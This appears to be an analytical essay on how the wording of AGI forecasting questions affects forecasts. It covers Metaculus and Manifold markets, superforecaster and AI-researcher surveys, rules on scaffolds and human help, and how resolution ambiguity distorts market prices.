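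Manifold's much busier market, *AGI When?*, covers only a demanding adversarial Turing test, yet its expected date in May 2026 was 2046, ten years after the mirror's date for passing four tests, one of which is an adversarial Turing test. These dates would be incoherent if the two Turing tests were identical, because nobody can pass all four tests before passing one of them. The tests differ, and the busier market's version may be harder. But a commenter in a mid-2025 copy on Manifold noted that the market then agreed with Metaculus on 2030. It is hard to believe that passing the test became 16 years more distant over the following year, so it is more likely that these long-range prices are poor estimates.

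### What superforecasters made of nearly the same question

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on shorter-term questions, and 89 experts on AI and other risks. Over four months they made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them. They could earn rewards for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Nobody can check a forecast about 2060 for decades, so for long-range questions the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting the forecasts of another skilled group.

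One question was when a "unified AI system" would pass four tests: a two-hour adversarial Turing test, questions from many fields of expertise, the APPS programming problems, and learning Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours. This is question 5121 with the model car replaced by the Atari game from question 3479. Hadshar ranks it as harder than 3479 and easier than 5121. Most people would expect the car to be harder than the game, but the question isn't strictly a weaker version of 5121, because 5121 has no Atari test.

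On 31 October 2022, Metaculus had medians of 2028 for the easier question and 2040 for the harder one. The tournament's experts said 2046 and its superforecasters said 2060 for a question of intermediate difficulty, which should have a median between Metaculus's two dates.

Wording can't explain much of that. Superforecasters and experts in the tournament read the same text and still differed by 14 years, more than the 12-year gap between Metaculus's two questions on the same day. The groups were small, with 32 to 34 superforecasters and 23 or 24 experts answering, and only nine of the experts specialised in AI. But Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. They found that different definitions explain some of the disagreement about AGI, but that people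 with similar training who look at the same data in the same organisation still often disagree about timelines.

Larger changes in wording produced large differences among the tournament's superforecasters. They gave even odds that the four-test system would exist by 2060, but a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050, and a 74.8% chance by 2100. In a follow-up survey, they gave a 13% chance by 2070 of AGI defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. For AI that raised world output to more than 15% above its previous peak within a year, the figure was 3.8%.

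These definitions describe very different events, so most of the spread is probably sensible, but some of it isn't. In the same follow-up survey, about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least even odds by 2070, yet about 38% agreed with the statement that it would arise by the end of 2072. The survey also had no rewards or team discussion, and ChatGPT came out while it was running.

Superforecasters have since moved their dates earlier. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), their median date for AGI was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. The definition required a commercially available system that could outperform 90% of professionals at most non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Both groups forecast when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed.

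Both medians assume that this happens before 2100, which each group thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the experts' median would be the year when their conditional forecast reached 62.5%, because 62.5% of 80% is 50%. That forecast reached 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so it would reach 62.5% in about 2057 if it rose steadily between those years. The words "if it happens before 2100" may therefore make the headline date about seven years earlier.

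### "All tasks" and "all occupations"

Surveys can give different wordings to randomly chosen groups at the same time, which forecasting platforms rarely do. The research group AI Impacts ran large surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, paid participants, and received 2,778 responses. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts tested the wording beforehand by having people explain aloud what they thought each question meant as they took the survey.

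In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared two ways of asking when AI would outperform people at everything. One group estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and another estimated when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. The table gives the year in which each group's combined forecast reached 50%.

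| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able, or very nearly able, to do every occupation. That makes it hard to justify the 69-year gap in 2023 between forecasts for the two versions of the question, which received 1,714 and 774 answers.

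Grace and colleagues don't know why the two versions of the question produced different forecasts. The word "occupation" may bring to mind a whole person with colleagues and responsibilities. Also, only the first version told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the second, respondents estimated when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest job to automate may well have led them to give later dates.

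The survey's other comparison was cleaner because all respondents saw the same definition of the milestone. Half of them gave the year by which they expected a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of success. The other half gave the chance of success within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For "every task", the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years and the second group's within 34, so changing only the form of the question doubled the forecast wait.

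Neither experiment tested a unity clause. Both definitions use the words "unaided machines", which presumably rule out human help but don't settle whether a machine may use tools that people wrote for the task. Neither definition requires a single system. The occupation version requires only that "for any occupation, machines could be built" to do the work, so each job could have a different machine. Both versions resemble T_any from the earlier formulas.

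The surveys do show that experts' forecasts can violate a simple logical ordering by decades. This is a reason not to assume that forecasters would respect the ordering of T_any and T_one.

The newest edition of the survey polled more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024. Todd (2026) points out in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that their median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution came in September 2026. A stricter rule about human help or peer review might have delayed that milestone by a few years, but the estimate was about 28 years too late because the researchers had misjudged how quickly AI would improve at mathematics.

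No known study has varied a unity clause or a scaffold rule while keeping the rest of a forecasting question the same. A survey using AI Impacts' method could do this by showing half of the respondents the "every task" definition as it stands and the other half the same definition with "one system" in place of "machines". Until someone does this, any figure for how many years a unity clause adds to a forecast is a guess.

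### Do forecasters read the criteria?

A clause can affect a forecast only if the forecaster reads it, and people who follow Metaculus have argued since 2020 about whether forecasters do. In a 2024 exchange, one critic thought the median dates were far too early for anyone who took the text seriously, citing the limit on SAT exams and the refusals that would give commercial models away in a Turing test. The critic thought forecasters were going by how close AGI felt. Another participant found it unclear whether people were forecasting the criteria or their own idea of AGI.

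Others argue that experienced Metaculus users routinely look for differences between what a question seems to mean and what its text requires, and that the people who quote the forecasts are the ones who overlook them. Some of the first comments on Leong's post support this. Leong had presented the 2036 median as a sign that people should prepare for short timelines. A reader warned that the question concerned one system passing four tests that AI could already nearly pass, and that passing them would not be enough to automate all human work.

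Metaculus lets users suggest and vote on key factors that could affect a forecast. In October 2025, the top factor on the page for question 3479 was a Chinese war over Taiwan, with 27 votes. A joke about an AI enrolling at an art school in Vienna had 22, and the others concerned AI agents, power-grid delays and computing contracts. None of the factors shown mentioned Atari, the SAT or Turing tests, and none of those shown for question 5121 in February 2026 mentioned robots or model cars. These lists are weak evidence of what forecasters consider, because few people vote and a forecaster might not bother to list an obstacle that is already in the criteria. But someone who had calculated the median from the four tests would probably have chosen different factors.

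Careful readers such as Sarma and colleagues also make mistakes. They attribute the late date for full automation of labour to a requirement for economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey's instructions were to "Think feasibility, not adoption." Language models drafted most of the RAND text and people reviewed it, but the error remained.

At least one trader in Manifold's "weak AGI" market cited the unity clause, along with Montezuma's Revenge, as a reason for betting on No. This is the most direct evidence that the clause has influenced a bet, but it doesn't show how much, because the trader gave two reasons. Another trader in that market thought AI had met every condition except the Turing test and unification, and called unification "somewhat subjective".

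The market's creator, however, planned to go by expert opinion and his own. A trader asked how the market would resolve if experts agreed that a system was weak AGI but it definitely couldn't beat Montezuma's Revenge, and no answer appears in the discussion. The person betting on the strict text therefore also needed the creator to apply it. The price of Yes was 29% in a copy of the page that still showed the trader's question unanswered.

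## How can a question be worded so that scaffolds do not cause disputes?

A question writer can prevent most disputes about scaffolds, but must first decide what the forecast is for. A company that wants to know when software could do its accounts needs a different rule than a researcher who wants to know whether models can learn an unfamiliar game.

### Should scaffolds count?

The case for counting any scaffold is that a system's effects depend on what it can do in use, and hardly anyone uses a bare model. If a model with a good scaffold can do the accounts, the effect on accountants is the same whoever wrote the scaffold. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that people read a single benchmark score as a measure of the model, of progress in the field, or of the complete agent. They argue that only the last reading is well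 defined.

Forecasts that ignore scaffolds can also predict milestones too late. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's research on forecasting bots, found that the five best bots with scaffolds beat a version without one by 5 to 11 points per question. Models without scaffolds were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so a good scaffold raised scores by as much as roughly nine months of model progress.

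The line between model and scaffold also changes over time. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which began as an outside scaffold around GPT-3 and which OpenAI later built into its o1 model. A rule against scaffolds would have excluded the technique when it was used with GPT-3 but allowed it in o1.

The same paper argues for restricting scaffolds because a score from a task-specific scaffold partly measures the intelligence of the people who built it. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a handcrafted harness. On another game, it scored 0% either way.

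Both arguments are right about different forecasts. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, put this in statistical terms using results from 22 benchmarks. They define the reliability of a ranking as

reliability = signal / (signal + noise)

where both quantities are variances. Some models do unusually well with particular scaffolds. That is signal for a customer choosing a complete system, but noise for someone who wants to rank the models themselves. Reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for rankings of complete systems and only 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of models.

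Adding test problems makes a model ranking more reliable only up to a limit. With unlimited problems, the ranking's reliability approaches V / (V + W/n), where V is the variance between models that persists across scaffolds, W is the variance from particular pairings of model and scaffold, and n is the number of scaffolds tested. If V and W are equal and the test uses two scaffolds, the limit is 1/1.5, or 67%. Adding a third scaffold would raise the limit to 75%. So if a question about which company has the best model is settled on one scaffold, the answer depends partly on which model suits that scaffold.

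### Restricting the software

Naming a reference scaffold makes results easier to compare, but the question also has to specify the version. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found three entries on a 500-problem programming benchmark that used the same model and nominally the same scaffold at different dates. They solved 198, 277 and 314 problems. A reference scaffold may also be flawed. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) relays a finding that one official scaffold for a customer-service benchmark loaded worked examples that overlapped with the test.

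A rule allowing only general scaffolds doesn't tie the question to one piece of software. But somebody has to inspect the prompts and code, and traders may still disagree about what they find, as they did over Confluence's ARC-AGI-2 scaffold. The rule is harder to apply when models build their own scaffolds. In Lehmann and Vahdati's *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), each model used the same starting program to build a harness for ARC-AGI-3, played five practice games and rewrote the harness twice. Scores ranged from zero to nearly perfect. Because the finished harnesses were made for the benchmark, a ban on all game-specific code would exclude them, but a ban on game-specific aids made by people would not.

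Freezing the system before the attempt prevents the kind of help that disqualified Gemini's first Pokémon win, but it also prevents repairs. *AI forecasting in 2026* mentions a bot that lost 80 points on one question because of an error with units, which reveals little about the model's judgement. A rule can allow repairs if the attempt then starts again, as Joel Zhang promised for Gemini's second run, but restarting a long run can mean repeating hundreds of hours of work.

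### Restricting money and human help

A spending cap stops a developer from reaching a milestone by brute force. Ajeya Cotra argued in January 2026, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, that the exact cap rarely matters, because an AI usually either can't do a task at any realistic price or can do it far more cheaply than a person. In doubtful cases, she would set the cap at about what a person would charge. That is a sensible default, though the exact cap did matter for o3's expensive result on ARC-AGI-1.

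Caps on running costs also leave out the builders' time. Among the ten best bots in Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament, some took under 40 hours to build and others more than four months of full-time work. Marcus and Brundage suggested limiting both computing and labour for this reason.

A log of human interventions is useful only if it records what people did, because a count would give a decisive hint the same weight as restarting a crashed program. *MatHarness* (2026), on a system for materials research, sorts interventions into seven categories, which separate correcting a simulation from changing the goal or ruling out a method. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), people gave the agent a list of five possible research directions as illustrations, and its later hypotheses included adaptations of all five. The paper counts the list as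 an intervention that shaped the research, although a developer could honestly have described it as background.

The log usually comes from the developer, who wants the result to count, and it takes time to read. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) found in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that an expert needed 13 minutes on average to resolve an ordinary question carefully. A log of a 300-hour game would take much longer.

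### Letting someone else decide

A question can refer to a leaderboard and leave the choice of scaffold to whoever runs the leaderboard. A list of predictions for 2026 on Manifold (2025) does this for FrontierMath and for METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task AI can complete. Any change in the leaderboard's method then affects the question. In March 2026 *ARC-AGI-3* stated that its official leaderboard would use no harness, but by September ARC Prize was publishing scores obtained with two harnesses. Cotra noted in January that METR would need new tasks to measure the 24-hour horizon she was forecasting.

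A named judge can handle cases that nobody foresaw. Manifold's market *Discourse about AGI and superintelligence will become less fashionable and less common* resolves according to how the *Forbes* columnist Rob Toews judges his own prediction, even if the market's creator disagrees. The creator feels free to bet because Toews decides the result. But traders then have to forecast the judge's opinion as well as the event.

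The judge can also be a model. *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* describes markets that use the forecasters' own grades or, if there are none, an Anthropic model given the exact wording. In a sample that Bosse and colleagues checked by hand, AI agents resolved about 4% of questions wrongly. The agents running on Gemini 3 Pro tended to avoid annulling questions and to accept search results without checking whether the criteria allowed that source. This would be a serious weakness in a dispute about scaffolds, because headlines announcing that an AI has beaten a game usually don't mention the software that helped it.

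When people want to know about both models and complete systems, it is best to ask two questions with the same task and deadline, one allowing any scaffold and the other only a plain one. The gap between the forecasts shows how much difference people expect scaffolds to make. But asking two questions divides forecasters' attention, and somebody has to run the test both ways. A company that has passed with its best scaffold has little reason to publish a worse score with a plain one.

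### Cotra's generic scaffold

In her January post, Cotra listed ten tasks that AI might be able to do by the end of 2026, giving five about an 80% chance and five about 20%. For the easier game task, she allowed "only a generic scaffold" that gave no more help than the one in Claude Plays Pokémon, and no special training. For tasks that would be too expensive to test, she planned to rely on the judgement of friends who understood current AI.

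She graded all ten on Planned Obsolescence as of 13 August, with help from two models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol. Her vocabulary is confusing because she calls a forecast "falsified" when AI has done the task, even if she had expected it to.

| Area | Easier task (80%) | August grade | Harder task (20%) | August grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Pokémon or similar, as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not yet |
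| Logistics | Organise a child's party for about 20 | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 | Not yet |
| Video | A coherent four-minute story | Not yet, but close | A festival-style film of over ten minutes | Not yet |
| Game design | A simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | An excellent, much more ambitious game | Not yet |
| Mathematics | The hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

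The scaffold clause caused no trouble. For the Pokémon task, Cotra cited Claude Opus 4.7's win and a June run in which Fable finished another Pokémon game, FireRed, in about 50 hours. She didn't describe Fable's scaffold, and her clause doesn't specify which version of Claude's scaffold sets the limit, although that scaffold changed during the year. A stricter judge might have asked about both. For Slay the Spire 2, a card game, the clause would probably have excluded a project with a highly specialised harness, but that project played far below a top player's level anyway, winning six of ten games at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 two levels higher.

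Cotra's doubts were about other things, such as whether an AI had already organised a child's party. Fable thought one probably had, without anyone documenting it, while Sol thought not. Cotra leaned towards Sol, but added that an agent might manage it if somebody spent more effort on the scaffold, and more money, than a party would justify. Several visual novels on sale were advertised as almost entirely AI-made, but she suspected that people had contributed more than the single paragraph her wording allowed.

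She graded the mathematics task as ambiguous because it asked for a paper. AI agents had by then settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs, but several people told her that the agents couldn't explain their work well enough to write it up. She had been thinking mainly of the mathematics and felt that AI had beaten the forecast "in spirit". She could leave the grade ambiguous because no money depended on it, whereas a prediction market would have had to pay somebody.

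### Pfau's unlimited scaffold

Jacob Pfau, an AI alignment researcher, allowed any amount of scaffolding in his Manifold question *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?*. If no AI had beaten the community by the end of 2025, and no negative result had appeared in the last quarter of the year, the market would resolve to his estimate of the probability that one engineer could have done it with a pre-2026 AI. The engineer would have four months to fine-tune and scaffold the AI, and would need to beat the community's average Brier score (a measure of forecasting error) on all of Metaculus's yes/no questions.

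This prevents the market from resolving No merely because nobody made the attempt. It also changes what traders are forecasting. If p is the chance of a clear success, n the chance of a clear failure, and c the credence that Pfau would otherwise settle on, a Yes share is worth

p + (1 − p − n) × c

With p = 10%, n = 20% and c = 60%, the share is worth 52 cents, and most of that value comes from one person's opinion. Pfau's promise not to trade was an important safeguard, though he later regretted making it.

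Even with every scaffold allowed, traders asked whether fine-tuning counted and how many of Metaculus's questions the AI had to answer, and Pfau added details in reply. The description doesn't say whether the AI may see the community's forecast. If it may, a scaffold could copy that forecast and adjust it only where there was good reason to. The creator of a similar Manifold market, *By which years will AI be shown to have a better log*, ruled this out after a trader asked.

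Pfau's Manifold market stood at 47% in an early copy and 51% in a later one. The later copy still gave a closing date of 2 January and showed no resolution. It is not known how Pfau resolved the market.

Later evidence suggests that a price near 50% was reasonable. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, models without scaffolds were approaching the community's accuracy in May 2026. If a good scaffold puts a model nine months ahead, a scaffolded model from December 2025 should perform about as well as one without a scaffold from September 2026, which would be close to the community's level. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a stronger result on a different test, but that doesn't settle what AI from 2025 could do.

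### Does a little ambiguity matter?

People disagree about whether these clauses are worth the time they take to write. *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* argues that when the facts don't settle a market, traders bet on what they know about the person resolving it, so the price stops being informative about the world. *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful* made the same complaint in 2024 about Polymarket's market on the Venezuelan presidential election.

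In the discussion that followed, one participant thought it would be fine if about 5% of markets ended in dispute, because traders could price in the risk and someone with thousands of bets would win about as many disputes as they lost. A critic compared this to a share that has a 95% chance of following Google's stock and a 5% chance of following the number of hairs on its chief executive's head. The share would still have a price, but nobody could tell what a fall in that price meant. The critic added that disputes are most likely over controversial events, when people most need a source they can trust.

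If a fraction q of questions are ambiguous and settled by a coin toss, a contract that pays $1 if an event with probability F happens should trade at (1 − q)F + q/2 dollars. For a 90% event, that is 88 cents when q is 5%, but about 77 cents when q is a third.

Bosse and colleagues estimate that Metaculus has annulled about 8% of its questions across all subjects. In 2024, Pfau guessed that a third of the AI questions on Metaculus and two thirds of those on Manifold were ambiguous enough to move his forecast by more than ten points. He complained that most benchmark questions leave unclear whether a system may search the web or take a majority vote over many attempts. These are one trader's guesses, and many such ambiguities never lead to a dispute. A reader of Astral Codex Ten described a similar problem with a contest question about an "AI created song". The reader's forecast ranged from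 5% to 80%, depending on how much human help was allowed.

The argument that traders can price in ambiguity is weaker for AI than for other subjects, because it assumes that unexpected resolutions are independent of each other. A trader who assumes that scaffolds count could lose on a dozen AI markets because of that one assumption. Annulling a market doesn't undo the harm. Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* notes that annulment takes back the profits of people who correctly predicted a price movement and had already sold.

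More precise rules risk excluding outcomes that fit the question's headline. A reply to the earlier post describes a Kalshi market on whether the US government would forgive student debt. The rules required a law or an executive order, but the government announced the relief by another route, so traders who had correctly predicted forgiveness lost money. Another reply suggests separately stating the question, how it will be resolved and how the two relate, so that traders know which prevails if they conflict.

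### Rewriting a loose question

Suppose someone asks, "Will an AI beat a long role-playing game without human help before 2028?" because they want to know whether AI can learn and plan in an unfamiliar game. The most useful change is to require developers to hand over their software before the game comes out. Nobody can then build a map or a puzzle solver for the game in advance, and the models can't have trained on walkthroughs. The table addresses the likely objections one by one, and its right-hand column is the finished question.

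| Objection | Clause |
|---|---|
| Which game, and what counts as beating it? | Before 1 January 2028, will an AI system reach the closing credits of one of three role-playing games? The judge will choose the games from those due for release in 2027, and will name them at least a month before they come out. |
| Must it be a single model? | The system may contain any number of models, sub-agents and tools. |
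| Did people build aids for this game? | The developer must give the judge a copy of all prompts and software, and a fixed version of every model, before the game's release, and may use nothing else. The system may write its own notes and tools during play. |
| What may it see? | It receives only the screen and sound, uses only the ordinary controls and has no internet access. |
| Did anyone help during the run? | People may restart crashed equipment from the last saved state. Any other intervention ends the attempt. |
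| How many tries, at what cost? | Each developer has three attempts at each game and may carry nothing over between them. Each attempt may cost up to $10,000 at public prices, or at the developer's audited cost if there is no public price. |
| How will anyone know? | The developer must publish a full recording and a log of every human action by 31 January 2028. Without them, the attempt doesn't count. |
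| Who decides? | The judge, named on this page, may not trade. These clauses prevail over the headline. |
| What about the best system anyone could build? | A companion question allows any software that is ready before the attempt begins, even if people made it for this game. |

The writer is interested in ability rather than price, so the $10,000 limit is much more than a person would charge to play for thirty hours. The early deadline for software excludes any developer who becomes interested after the game comes out, but the companion question covers them.

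The clauses leave one dispute unresolved, over scaffolds built for role-playing games in general. A developer could build one with a map-drawing program for caves, a sub-agent for planning battles and a prompt with advice about talking to every villager. The clauses would allow it because nothing in it was made for the chosen game, but people would have supplied some of the understanding that the writer hoped to test. *ARC-AGI-3* calls this domain-specific overfitting. A clause banning it would have to distinguish advice about role-playing games from advice about any long task, and an instruction such as "write down where you have been" could count as either.
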